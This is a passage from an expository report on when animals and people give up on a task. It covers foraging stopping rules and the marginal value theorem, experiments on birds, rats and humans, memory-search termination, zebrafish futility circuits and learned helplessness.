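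The two factors (x+r)! cancel. What is left splits into a part that contains x but not r, and the part

(m e^(−at))^r / r!.

Only this second part matters for r, the number of prey remaining. It has the form of a Poisson distribution with mean m·e^(−at) and does not contain x, so the animal should expect the same number of remaining prey whether it has caught none or twelve. The animal's expected catch rate, a·m·e^(−at), depends only on time, so it should leave after a fixed time. With m = 10, a = 0.1 and five minutes of travel, that time is again 8.6 minutes.

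In an evenly stocked habitat, every patch starts with exactly 10 prey, so each catch leaves one fewer, while a long wait without a catch is just bad luck. An animal that has caught five prey can expect to catch more at a rate of 0.5 per minute, and after the sixth the rate falls to 0.4. The best rule is to leave after the sixth catch, because this gives a long-run rate of 0.446 per minute, which is more than the animal could expect from staying for a seventh.

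In a clumped habitat, many patches hold little or nothing and a few hold a great deal. A standard model for this is the negative binomial distribution. If k measures how even the patches are (a smaller k means stronger clumping), the expected number of prey left is

e^(−at) (k + x) / (k/m + 1 − e^(−at)).

This grows with x, so each catch is a sign that more prey are left. With a mean of 10 and k = 1, one patch in eleven is empty and about 15% hold 20 prey or more. The table below gives the expected number of prey left after 8.6 minutes in each habitat.

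| Prey caught so far | Evenly stocked | Randomly stocked | Clumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

In the clumped habitat the animal learns most in the first minute. If it catches nothing, the expected number of prey left drops from 10 to 4.6, whereas in the randomly stocked habitat it drops only to 9.0. A single catch at the end of that minute would raise the 4.6 to 9.3. The animal therefore has good reason to leave after a dry spell and to stay longer after a catch.

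For these three habitats, the long-run catch per minute is as follows when the animal uses the best setting for each rule.

| Rule | Evenly stocked | Randomly stocked | Clumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 0.45 | may never leave | may never leave |
| Fixed time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Giving-up time | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The fixed-time rule does equally well in every habitat because it ignores what the animal has caught. The giving-up-time rule, set at about three minutes, does 18% better than the fixed-time rule in the clumped habitat and slightly worse in the others. The fixed-number rule does slightly better than the alternatives in the one habitat that suits it, and very badly elsewhere. An animal that waits for a sixth prey will wait forever in a patch that started with five, unless it can tell that the patch is empty. About 7% of patches in the randomly stocked habitat start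 with fewer than six prey, compared with 44% in the clumped habitat.

A small amount of impatience would keep the animal from getting stuck in the patch. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2019) models the decision to leave as a running score that triggers departure when it reaches a threshold. In pure counting, only food changes the score. In a "robust" version, the score also drifts towards the threshold over time, so the animal eventually leaves even if it finds nothing more.

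In clumped patches, the giving-up-time rule is the best of these three but not the best possible. It resets at each catch, so it treats an animal that has just made its first catch in ten minutes like one that has just made its twelfth. A better rule would use both the number of catches and the time spent. Iwasa and colleagues suggested leaving when the expected rate of catching falls to a critical level. But Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, explains that this too can be wrong, because an animal in a new patch gains information along with food. It may do well to stay for a while in a patch that seems poor, to find out whether it is. The gambler in the earlier example kept playing an unpromising machine for the same reason.

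Green calculated how much a forager can gain by using its catches to decide when to leave a patch. In one habitat with strongly clumped prey, a forager that searched every patch completely would find 4.5 prey per unit of time, while one that made the best use of this information would find 8.1. When he mixed large and small patches, a forager that used its catches but ignored patch size lost only about 1%.

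### What animals do

In an early test, published in 1974, Krebs, Ryan and Charnov let black-capped chickadees search for bits of mealworm in artificial pine cones in a large aviary. Even after a long run of patches with the same number of prey, the birds did not learn to expect that number. Nor did they seem to spend a constant time in each patch, although the data on this were less clear. But their giving-up time was roughly constant across all the patches in a habitat, and it was shorter in habitats where they caught prey faster. The researchers took this as support for Charnov's model.

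Green argues that the experimenters did not know how prey were distributed in the birds' natural habitat, the best solution to the problem they had set, or how to analyse their data. According to a later result by Iwasa and colleagues, a bird in evenly stocked patches should have counted its prey. Chickadees might use a giving-up time anyway if their food in the wild is clumped, but the experiment could not show this. The shorter giving-up times in richer habitats are also weak evidence that the birds used this rule, because even a bird that left at random moments would, on average, have made its last catch more recently where catches come faster.

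Other studies tested the theorem itself. Cowie varied how long great tits had to travel between artificial trees, and *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (2025) reports that the birds stayed longer when travel took longer, following the curve the theorem predicts. Many other species show the same tendency. This is weak evidence of which rule an animal uses, because any of the three rules can produce longer stays if the animal adjusts its setting to the travel time.

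In a 1984 experiment, Lima offered wild downy woodpeckers 60 artificial trees, each a wooden dowel with 24 holes covered with tape. In one version, 60% of the trees were empty and the rest had bits of sunflower seed in 12 of the holes. This extreme clumping should favour discouragement as a stopping rule. The chance that the first three holes are empty in a stocked tree is 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22, or 0.11, so after three empty holes the probability that the tree is stocked falls from 0.4 to about 0.07.

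A bird that searches every hole of any tree where it finds a seed does best by leaving a tree if the first three holes are empty. Green calculated that this rule yields 0.295 seeds per hole searched, counting travel as four holes. The best possible rule yields 0.303, because the bird also leaves a tree where it has already found most of the seeds. Searching every tree completely yields 0.171.

The woodpeckers usually abandoned a tree after a few empty holes, and searched all or nearly all of it if they found a seed early. They did not always leave after exactly three empty holes, and sometimes left after one or two. Although their rule varied a good deal, Green estimates that they achieved 0.286, more than 94% of the maximum. He concludes that one should judge foraging by the food it brings in, not by how closely the behaviour follows the best rule.

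Some animals adjust their giving-up time as they go. In experiments that Green reviews, parasitic wasps' giving-up time depended on how many hosts they had found, and bluegill sunfish persisted longer after finding more food. Such adjustment suits a clumped habitat better than a single fixed giving-up time does, because catches there are a reason to expect more.

### Staying too long

Animals that respond to travel time and depletion in the right direction may still leave at the wrong moment. The usual error is overstaying, which researchers also call overharvesting.

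*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) studied rats that collected shrinking amounts of liquid. The rats left sooner when the reward shrank faster, as the theorem predicts, but they stayed about two trials too long on average. The error was larger when the reward shrank slowly. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats overstayed in every condition, though their first visits of a session were close to the best length or shorter. Later visits kept getting longer, in some conditions reaching almost double the best length.

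Overstaying is common but not universal. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023) found that a large sample of rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when delays were long. Rats would produce this pattern if they responded to the delay less than they should. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) found overstaying only in some of its human participants.

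Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, list several explanations researchers have offered. One is that leaving too early does more harm than leaving too late. In the example with 10 prey and five minutes of travel, an animal that leaves 4.6 minutes too early, after 4 minutes, loses 14% of its best long-run rate, compared with 5% for one that leaves 4.6 minutes too late. An animal that cannot control its leaving time precisely should therefore aim to leave somewhat later than the theorem's optimal time.

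Leaving times vary widely. Scholey and colleagues studied 68 people and eight rats in three foraging tasks, including the milk game. In their model, the forager has some chance of leaving at every step, and this chance rises as the reward falls. This randomness was enough to explain how much each forager's leaving times varied, but the foragers did not adjust it to the habitat's average reward in the best way. Variability can thus explain some overstaying, but probably not stays twice as long as the best length. In the example with 10 prey, an animal that stayed 17 minutes instead of 8.6 would lose about 12%, nearly as much as it would by leaving after 4 minutes.

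Learning could also explain the error, because an animal that doesn't yet know how rich its habitat is can't know the average to compare its patch with. If this were the full explanation, the error should shrink with experience, but in the 2025 rat study it grew as each session went on. Simonelli and colleagues also mention an explanation based on how animals perceive time.

Some of these animals may not be staying too long. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) suggests that rats consider other things besides food, including the risk from predators, the company of other rats, the energy they spend and the chance to learn about their surroundings. Olsson and Holmgren calculated in 2000 that if travelling between patches is riskier than feeding in them, a forager that minimizes its risk from predators should stay longer in each patch than one that maximizes its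 intake. Laboratory rats have no predators to avoid, but they may still behave as if they did.

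## People searching memory, solving puzzles and waiting

The reasons for giving up are easier to study in people than in foraging animals. A psychologist can ask a person to press a key when she gives up, record what she had found by then, and change how much another minute of effort is worth to her, whereas an ecologist who sees a bird leave a tree has to guess what it was counting or timing.

### Recalling words from a list

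Theories of memory commonly treat recall as a search, and a model of a search needs a rule for when to stop. In 1968 Atkinson and Shiffrin suggested several such rules, including a time limit and a count of events. Later modellers adopted one or another with little evidence, because most experiments gave people a fixed time for recall, so participants did not have to decide when to stop.

In a 2007 experiment, Dougherty and Harbison let people decide when to stop searching their memory. Participants studied twelve lists of ten words, each with its own cue word. After every three lists they saw a cue, said aloud all the words they could remember from its list, and pressed the space bar when they could produce no more. The experiment measured the total time spent searching and the exit latency, which is the time between the last word and the key press.

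Harbison, Dougherty and colleagues (2009), in *On the lawfulness of the decision to terminate memory search*, report two experiments on when people stop searching memory. The more words a person recalled, the longer she searched in total, but the sooner she quit after recalling the last one. The researchers compared this pattern with the predictions of four stopping rules, using a model in which a person repeatedly samples her memory and each sample either yields a new word or fails.

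A limit on the total number of failures predicts both results: people who recall more words search longer in total but have a shorter exit latency. Suppose each attempt takes half a second and a person stops after 30 failures. If she recalls two words, she makes 32 attempts in 16 seconds, and if she recalls five, she makes 35 in 17.5 seconds. If her failures are spread evenly before, between and after her successes, ten follow the last word in the first case and five in the second, so her exit latency falls from 5 seconds to 2.5. In practice, new words become harder to find as recall goes on, and more of the failures come at the end. Two other stopping rules don't fit the results. If people stopped after a fixed total time, they would all search equally long however many words they found, and if they stopped a fixed time after the last success, the exit latency would always be the same.

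In *A Rational Analysis of Memory Search Termination*, Davelaar, Yu and colleagues report that only the total-failures rule fitted both the direction and the size of the effects. They also mention Laming's proposal that recall ends when the same word comes to mind again, but a simulation of that rule did not reproduce the exit latencies. The fall in exit latency itself seems solid. Dougherty, Harbison and Davelaar (2014), in *Optional stopping and the termination of memory retrieval*, call it the main finding of research with this method.

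Counting failures is a form of discouragement, even though the person keeps repeating one method, as a foraging animal does. It also suits recalling a word list, because the person knows roughly how many words the list held. Each word she recalls leaves fewer to find, as with food in an evenly stocked patch.

### Paying people to remember

Davelaar and colleagues then asked when stopping would pay. If each word is worth b points and each second costs a points, the value of a search that has lasted t seconds is

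V(t) = Q + bN(t) − at,

where Q is a constant and N(t) is the number of words recalled so far. For a list of L words, they take N(t) to be L(1 − e^(−λ(t−δ))), where λ sets the speed of recall and δ is a short delay before it starts. The value is highest when

bLλe^(−λ(t−δ)) = a,

that is, when the rate of finding words, times the worth of a word, has fallen to the cost of time. Take a list of ten words and a λ of 0.4. If a word earns 100 points and a second costs 100, the best search lasts about 3.5 seconds after recall starts and finds 7.5 words on average. With 150 points per word and a cost of 50, it lasts 6.2 seconds. With 50 per word and a cost of 150, it lasts only 0.7 seconds.

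To explain the exit latency, they also had to assume that a person weighs the worth of one more word against the value she has already accumulated. The more words she has recalled, the less the next one matters to her and the sooner she gives up on it. The resulting curves follow the 2007 data closely (R² = 0.946). But someone who wanted the most points would ignore the points she already had, so this assumption is more a claim about psychology than a consequence of rational choice.

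They tested the model by changing the payoffs. Of 45 people recruited, 43 provided usable data. Each recalled 32 lists of 5 to 11 words. For the first 16 lists, everyone gained 100 points per correct word and lost 100 per second and per wrong word. For the other 16, one group had easier terms (gaining 150 and losing 50) and the other had harder ones (gaining 50 and losing 150). As predicted, people on the harder terms searched for less time and quit sooner after their last word. Under the model, people on the easier terms should also have searched longer, but their times did not change.

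Davelaar and colleagues suggest that people adjust when they are losing and otherwise keep a habit that works. Even the group that adjusted did not adjust enough. On the harder terms, people ended with an average of −161 points, although they would have lost almost nothing by pressing the space bar immediately.

### Puzzles without a solution

In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007) had participants divide their time between two word puzzles, so quitting one meant starting the other. The puzzles were, for example, two sets of letters from which to make as many words as possible. People switched often and spent more time on the set that allowed more words, but they waited longer after their last word before leaving the poorer set. A forager that always left after the same time without a catch would not show this difference. People who recall few words similarly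 have long exit latencies.

Word puzzles reward solvers gradually, but the water-jar problems in Payne and Duggan's *Giving up problem solving* had an all-or-nothing goal. In these problems, the solver pours water between jars of known sizes to measure out a required amount. The problems studied had no solution, so every attempt ended in giving up. Participants knew the true probability that a problem would be solvable. Across three experiments, people worked longer when that probability was higher and when the problem had more possible states, meaning distinct ways to distribute the water among the jars.

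The earlier calculation with the five attempts predicts the first effect. The effect of size is less straightforward, because a larger problem gives people a reason to persist and a reason not to start. Each failed attempt rules out less, but each attempt is also less likely to succeed.

Whether a lower chance of success per attempt should make someone stop later or sooner depends on the prize. Suppose a problem has a one-half prior probability of being solvable, and the chance of success per attempt if it is solvable drops from one in five to one in ten. If the prize is worth 100 attempts, the best point to stop moves from 14 failures to 21. If it is worth only 20, the best point moves from 5 failures to 0 or 1, because the first attempt just breaks even. Payne and Duggan's participants may have valued a solution highly, or they may have worked through the states and stopped when few seemed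 left, which would be discouragement in almost exactly Simon's sense.

In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments in which Canadian university students worked on anagrams with several solutions. Some students knew they would see the answers after giving up, which could make them less persistent. If the aim is to learn the answer, giving up then becomes another way to achieve it.

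### A standard that falls as time passes

A person solving a puzzle often has a candidate answer long before she is sure of it, and has to decide when it is good enough. In the classic theory from the psychology of metacognition (people's monitoring and control of their own thinking), she decides by pure satisficing, which means she sets a target, such as 80% confidence, and works until she reaches it. If she did this, she would never stop working on a problem where she could not reach 80%, and her final confidence would be about the same on quick and slow problems. In most tasks, however, people are less confident in their slow answers.

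In 2014 the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed the diminishing criterion model to explain this. The solver submits her answer when her confidence reaches a required level, which falls the longer she works. She also has a limit on how long she is willing to work. For example, she might require 90% confidence after ten seconds but only 60% after forty, and at her time limit she submits whatever answer she has. The model combines impatience with satisficing in which the aspiration level falls. The time limit guarantees that she stops, and the falling level makes her more likely to stop before reaching it.

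A rival explanation is that people judge an answer by how easily it came, so slowness itself makes them doubt it. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, replies that confidence would then correlate very strongly with the time taken, but the correlations are usually moderate (−0.42 in one example). This argument is not decisive, because any noise in people's ratings would also weaken the correlation.

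Her 2014 data provide better evidence. Participants looked for a word that forms a phrase with each of three given words, and rated their confidence every 15 seconds. On average, confidence in the answer to a given problem rose as they worked, or stayed low if it had started low, so time alone was not lowering it. When they could answer "I don't know", they withheld their slowest answers. But they still submitted fairly slow answers in which they had little confidence, which someone with a fixed target would have withheld too.

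If a solver has limited time for each problem, it makes sense to accept answers with less confidence as time passes, for the same reason that Simon's house seller lowers her price as her last day approaches. This can also make sense without a time limit, because a problem still unsolved after a minute is probably hard. Another minute will probably add little confidence and could be spent on other problems.

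### The decision to answer "I don't know"

In the 2014 model, a solver opts out only when her time has run out. Ackerman reanalysed the data of the 44 people who had both submitted answers and opted out, and found that they often opted out earlier. They took an average of 44.2 seconds to opt out and 25.6 seconds to submit an answer, but their longest time was 69.6 seconds for opting out and 74.9 seconds for submitting an answer.

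She therefore added a third rule, a minimum confidence below which the solver decides further thought is hopeless. This is discouragement, but it depends on how promising the work looks rather than on how many methods have failed. To test the rule, she ran two new experiments and reanalysed an earlier one, with 596 people in all. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence, and then submitted the answer or opted out.

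In the first two experiments, people completed verbal analogies with four possible answers. The third used general-knowledge questions that asked for a number, such as the year the French Revolution started. A correct answer usually earned 2 points or pence, a wrong one lost 2, and opting out carried no penalty. One group could also earn a bonus for speed. Another began with 60 pence and lost 4 for each wrong answer.

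| Task and payment | Opted out | Confidence when submitting | Confidence when opting out | Correlation of time and confidence, submitted | Correlation of time and confidence, opted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, Israeli students | 13% | 73% | 30% | −0.37 | 0.10 |
| Analogies, online, first experiment | 13% | 81% | 39% | −0.29 | 0.03 |
| Analogies, online, second experiment | 12% | 82% | 43% | −0.41 | −0.07 |
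| The same, with a speed bonus | 12% | 81% | 44% | −0.46 | −0.11 |
| The same, with losses only | 23% | 81% | 47% | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| General knowledge, online | 41% | 72% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In the analogies, the confidence people required before submitting an answer fell with time in every group, but the confidence at which they opted out did not reliably change. The evidence for the second result is weak, because a person who opts out of 13% of about thirty problems does so only four times, too few to show anything but a steep trend. The general-knowledge questions provide more evidence, since people opted out of about thirteen each, and the confidence at which they opted out was flat there too.

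The general-knowledge questions are also an exception to the diminishing criterion. People were no less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, as the older theory of a fixed target predicts. Ackerman reports earlier support for the diminishing criterion in many tasks, and Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov applied it to real web searches in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*. But nobody has satisfactorily explained why the standard falls in some tasks and not in others.

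When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, an answer is worth submitting if it is more than 50% likely to be right. By that test people opted out sensibly, because the answers they withheld would have been right about 30% of the time among the students and 34% in the first online group. In the second online experiment the figure was 48%, so opting out gained people almost nothing.

They did less well when only losses were possible. A correct answer then earned nothing, so the best plan was to opt out of every problem immediately and keep the 60 pence. Only one of the 63 participants did so. Perhaps the others wanted to solve the analogies for their own sake, or thought the researchers expected them to try.

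People may also spend too long by default. The speed bonus cut the average time per problem from 13.9 seconds to 11.0. The success rate fell from 70% to 66%, but the differences in success between the three payment groups were not statistically significant.

### A big prize or a safe wage

In these experiments, a solver who doubts an answer can still submit it and may be right. Other goals bring no reward unless the person reaches them before a deadline, and working on them means giving up a reliable income. Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos (2019) analyse the choice between such a goal and a reliable income in *Make-or-Break*, using mathematics and simulation without testing people.

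The agent's score on the risky task grows at an average rate set by its skill, with random ups and downs. In the main comparison, the agent has 10 units of time and wins 1,000 if its score reaches 50. The safe task pays 50 per unit of time, or 500 if the agent spends all its time on it.

Suppose first that the agent must divide its time in advance and learns its score only at the end. Randomness is moderate, with a standard deviation of 5 after one unit of time that grows with the square root of time. An agent with a skill of 4 would average 40 on the risky task and reach 50 only 26% of the time. The risky task is worth about 264 to this agent, so it should spend all its time on the safe one. With a skill of 6, the chance rises to 74% and the value to 736, so the agent should spend all its time on the risky task. With a skill of exactly 5, the two tasks are worth the same. A small difference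 in ability can therefore justify a complete change of plan, whereas in the marginal value theorem a slightly longer journey calls for a slightly longer stay.

An agent that can see its score as it goes should either skip the risky task or start with it. If it starts with the risky task, it should switch to the safe one at most once, either after winning or when its score falls below a giving-up threshold. The threshold depends on the time left. At the start, the expected return from the risky task must exceed the 500 available from the safe task. Halfway through, the safe task can yield only 250 more, so a 25% chance of the prize is enough to justify continuing.

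The 25% figure assumes that the agent will never reconsider. Analytis and colleagues call an agent "myopic" if it repeatedly decides this way, and such an agent gives up too soon. With a skill of 5, it starts exactly at the point of indifference, so almost any early setback sends it to the safe task, and it won the prize in only 3.1% of the simulations. An agent using the best strategy won about half the time. Like the gambler described earlier, it tolerates setbacks because it can still leave later if things get worse.

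Calculating the best threshold requires working backwards from the deadline through every possible score, which takes about a million operations with 100 time steps and 100 score levels. Analytis and colleagues therefore tried two shortcuts. The first is never to give up after starting. The second is to consider giving up only at times 2, 4, 6 and 8, using the myopic calculation.

Never giving up did badly where success was unlikely from the start. With a skill of 4 and moderate randomness, it won in about 27% of cases and got nothing in the rest. But if the agent first checked whether the task was worth starting, never giving up beat the myopic strategy wherever the task passed, and came close to the best strategy when randomness was high. Checking at four fixed times did slightly better. With fewer checks, a temporary setback is less likely to end the attempt.

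In this setting, an agent that never gives up may just be using a simple rule that works well when luck plays a large part, although to an observer it would seem to be continuing because of what it has already put in (its sunk costs). The results assume that the agent knows its own skill, which people starting a doctorate or a business usually don't.

### Waiting for something that may not come soon

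A caller on hold cannot see any progress. Her only evidence is how long she has waited, and what this implies depends on how long such delays usually last.

Suppose a person receives 10 points after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 seconds. She can quit at any time, and a new trial begins two seconds after a reward or a quit. If she always waits for the reward, a trial takes 12 seconds on average and she earns 0.83 points per second. If she always quits after 10 seconds, she earns 0.53 points per second. After 10 seconds she has only 5 more to wait on average, so by quitting then she gives up a reward that is closer than when she started. Early in the wait, another second earns her only half a point on average, which is less than her overall rate, but she should stay because the chance of a reward in the next second rises as she waits. The ten keys in the earlier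 example had the same property.

Now suppose that half the delays last 4 seconds and half last 60. The best plan is to wait 4 seconds and quit if no reward has come, which earns 0.83 points per second. Always waiting for the reward earns 0.29. The expected remaining wait is 32 seconds when the trial starts, but it rises to 56 after 4 seconds without a reward. Someone who quits at that point still values the reward as much as before, but has learned that this is one of the long delays.

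McGuire and Kable tested whether people respond to this difference in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012). Participants could wait for a delayed reward or give up on it and move on. For one group, the delays made it worthwhile to keep waiting. For the other, most delays were short but a few were very long, so the longer participants had waited, the longer they could expect to keep waiting. The first group waited longer. Participants had to learn the pattern from the delays they experienced, so their persistence depended at least partly on what they had come to expect.

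In *Rational temporal predictions can underlie apparent failures to delay gratification* (2013), McGuire and Kable applied the idea to the "marshmallow test", in which a child may have one treat now, or two if she waits until the experimenter returns, usually without knowing when. Many children start to wait and then give in. Psychologists have often seen this as a failure of self-control, because the single treat was available all along and the child had first turned it down.

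Expectations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the second treat is worth 1 to a child and each minute of waiting takes away 0.05. If she thinks the experimenter is equally likely to come back at any moment within 20 minutes, she should wait until he does. If she thinks he will come back after either 5 minutes or an hour, with equal chances, she should wait 5 minutes and then eat the treat if he hasn't come back. This plan gains her 0.25 on average, whereas waiting until he returns would lose her 0.63. Two children with the same tastes and self-control could therefore get very different scores.

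McGuire and Kable also asked people to predict how much longer various delays would last, given the time already waited. In several everyday situations, the longer the wait so far, the longer people expected the rest of it to last. Quitting midway makes sense under this condition. Analytis and colleagues cite this work to support their view that perseverance is not merely a character trait.

Willpower may still play a part. A child who planned to wait twenty minutes but eats the treat after three, while still expecting the experimenter soon, has failed to keep to her plan. An observer could not tell her from a child who has sensibly revised her estimate of the delay by waiting time alone. Children may also differ in how unpleasant they find each minute of waiting, and a child who finds it very unpleasant may be just what people mean by an impatient one. The evidence from adults who learned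 about delays over many trials also applies imperfectly to a child who takes the test once and has to rely on what she already believes about adults and their promises. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to control how long the child expects to wait, or ask her before and during the test.

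## Animals and people facing goals they cannot reach

So far this report has treated discouragement as a decision about one task. Failing at one task can also make an agent less willing to try the next, even when it could succeed. In animals and people this reluctance may last seconds or days, and in people it often comes with a mood. Some agents make the opposite error and keep a goal they have good reason to drop.

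### A fish that swims without moving

A larval zebrafish that sees the ground drift forward beneath it swims in the same direction, which helps it hold its position in moving water. Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, used this reflex to study giving up. They held fish still in a virtual-reality chamber, showed them a moving pattern and recorded each attempt to swim. Normally an attempt made the pattern slide backward, as if the fish had moved. The experimenters then switched this feedback off, so that swimming had no visible effect. The fish swam harder at first, then stopped after some tens of seconds and stayed passive for about as long.

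The researchers could follow what happened in between because nearly every cell in the larva's brain is visible under a microscope. When the fish tries to swim and the scene does not respond, a group of neurons in the hindbrain fires and releases noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), a chemical messenger associated with arousal. The noradrenaline acts on astroglia, brain cells that are not neurons. Each failed attempt raises the calcium level inside these cells, and the level falls slowly, so the effects of failures in quick succession add up. High calcium leads to activity in another group of neurons, which suppresses swimming.

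Mu and colleagues also destroyed cells in the pathway, which made fish less likely to give up, and artificially activated the noradrenaline neurons or the astroglia, which made fish stop swimming. These results are evidence that the pathway helps cause fish to give up, whereas recordings alone would show only the order of events.

A leaky accumulator is a sensible way to count failures because it keeps scattered failures, which even a fish making good progress will have, from ending the attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each failed swim adds one unit, the total shrinks by 5% every second, and the fish stops at 15 units. With one failure per second, it stops after 28 swims. With one failure every two seconds, the total never gets past about 10, so the fish keeps going. This design resembles the giving-up-time rule of a foraging animal, except that the fish's total fades gradually,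 while the forager's clock resets at every catch.

Noradrenaline causes both the fish's burst of effort and its later passivity. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) blocked different noradrenaline receptors in turn. Prazosin, which prevents noradrenaline from raising calcium in the astroglia, reduced passivity but left the burst of effort intact. Propranolol, which blocks another type of receptor, weakened the burst without reliably changing passivity. Noradrenaline's fast effect makes the fish try harder, until a slower effect, through the astroglia, makes it give up.

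Chen and colleagues also found how the astroglia activate the neurons that suppress swimming. The astroglia release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells turn into adenosine, and the adenosine activates the neurons. Blocking one of these enzymes reduced passivity. Fish given caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also spent less of the futile period passive, though they struggled about as often as untreated fish. Caffeine has other effects on the brain, so the stronger evidence comes from a drug that blocks one particular adenosine receptor and had the same effect. Fish bred with an extra pump for removing calcium from their astroglia also stayed passive for less time.

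### A threshold that drugs and stress can move

A discouraged fish becomes passive but starts swimming again within a minute or so. A change in how readily it gives up can last longer. In *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance* (2025), Duque, Chen and colleagues briefly exposed fish to ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression in people. After the drug had washed out, the fish spent less time passive when their swimming had no effect, and the difference was still there a day later. They swam normally when swimming worked. They still swam harder when the feedback disappeared, so they had evidently registered the failure but kept trying for longer.

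Stress hormone had the opposite effect. Fish that spent 48 hours in hydrocortisone gave up more, though only when their swimming was futile, and ketamine reversed the change. Whole-brain recordings suggest that ketamine works by strongly overactivating the noradrenaline and astroglia circuit while it is present, after which the circuit responds less to failure. Duque and colleagues accurately describe the result as greater perseverance, but it isn't evidence of better judgement, because no amount of swimming would have helped in this apparatus.

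Researchers looked for the same pattern in mice as in fish, using a standard test in which a mouse hung by the tail struggles and then goes limp. Calcium in the astrocytes of one area of the cortex rose during the struggle and peaked as the mouse stopped. The evidence that such cells cause giving up still comes from the fish.

Stopping also saves energy, and the same circuit seems to track that. In a preprint, *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) halved the oxygen in the water. The fish swam less often, paused for longer and breathed faster. Swimming lowers the oxygen in a larva's brain by about 2% every ten seconds, and the level keeps falling for several seconds after the fish stops, so a fish that waited until its oxygen was low would stop too late. A model in which the fish predicts its oxygen level from its recent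 swimming explained four times as much of the variation in behaviour as one in which it reacts only to the current level.

The noradrenaline neurons detect low oxygen directly and also receive a copy of each swim command. The astroglia add up these neurons' output, and their calcium level predicts the oxygen shortage about eight seconds ahead. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the astroglia's calcium signals, fish in low oxygen behaved almost as they do in normal water.

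The label "discouragement" does not fully describe this pathway, which responds to failed attempts and also to successful attempts that take too much effort. Stopping for the second reason is closer to impatience, since the fish has used up the effort it can spare. A rational agent would weigh both failure and effort, so one circuit might naturally combine them, but these experiments do not show how a fish trades one off against the other.

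### Learned helplessness

The classic experiments on lasting discouragement used dogs. In *Failure to escape traumatic shock* (1967), the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier divided dogs into three groups. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks in a harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in the second group received shocks that started and ended at the same moments as those of a partner in the first, but pressing its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier.

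Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to control their earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to end their shocks did so badly, and only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks did. The dogs with control and those without it had received identical shocks, so the difference between them had to come from whether their behaviour could end the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and still expected this when they could escape.

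*Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes a similar experiment with people. One group could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while a second group's button did nothing. Later, both groups had a way to stop the noise, but the people whose button had not worked did not try to use it.

In the original theory, helplessness extends the five-attempt calculation, in which failures lower an agent's belief that a problem is solvable. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a place where 80% of problems are solvable or one where 20% are. As before, each attempt at a solvable problem has a one-in-five chance of success, and a solution is worth 20 attempts. Failure on one problem now makes the agent more pessimistic about the place, and so about the next problem. If it fails on every problem and considers only the current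 one, it will behave as follows.

| Problem | Belief at the outset that it is solvable | Attempts before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 5 |
| Second | 0.41 | 4 |
| Third | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.31 | 2 |
| Fifth | 0.29 | 1 |
| Ninth | 0.25 | 1 |
| Tenth | just under 0.25 | 0 |

The agent does not attempt the tenth problem. Every step follows from the evidence, yet about 4% of such agents will reach this point in the good kind of place, where four problems in five are solvable. They never recover from their bad luck, because once they stop trying they get no further evidence that could correct their belief. Seligman and colleagues found something like a remedy in dogs. Repeatedly dragging a helpless dog over the barrier, so that it experienced escape, usually got it to jump by itself.

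### Control as the thing learned

Maier and Seligman later reversed their theory of learned helplessness. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argue that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn control.

In experiments on learned helplessness, rats received shocks to the tail, which some of them could end by turning a wheel. Long shocks strongly activate neurons that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this activity makes the rats passive later. If a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the raphe neurons. When experimenters shut down that part of the cortex during the shocks, rats with control still learned to turn the wheel, but later behaved as helplessly as rats without control. When experimenters activated the same area in rats without control,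 those rats later escaped normally.

The second result is harder to reconcile with the 1967 theory. Nothing these rats did had affected the shocks, so they had every opportunity to learn that their actions were useless, yet they did not become passive. A defender of the theory could explain the first result by saying that without the cortex, a rat turns the wheel but doesn't learn that it is in control.

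The revision also explains why experience of control protects an animal. A rat that has controlled its shocks is less passive after later shocks that it cannot control, and this protection also depends on the prefrontal cortex. Maier and Seligman suggest that therapy for depression might work better by building an expectation of control than by arguing a patient out of her belief that she is helpless. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and it goes far beyond what the experiments on rats show.

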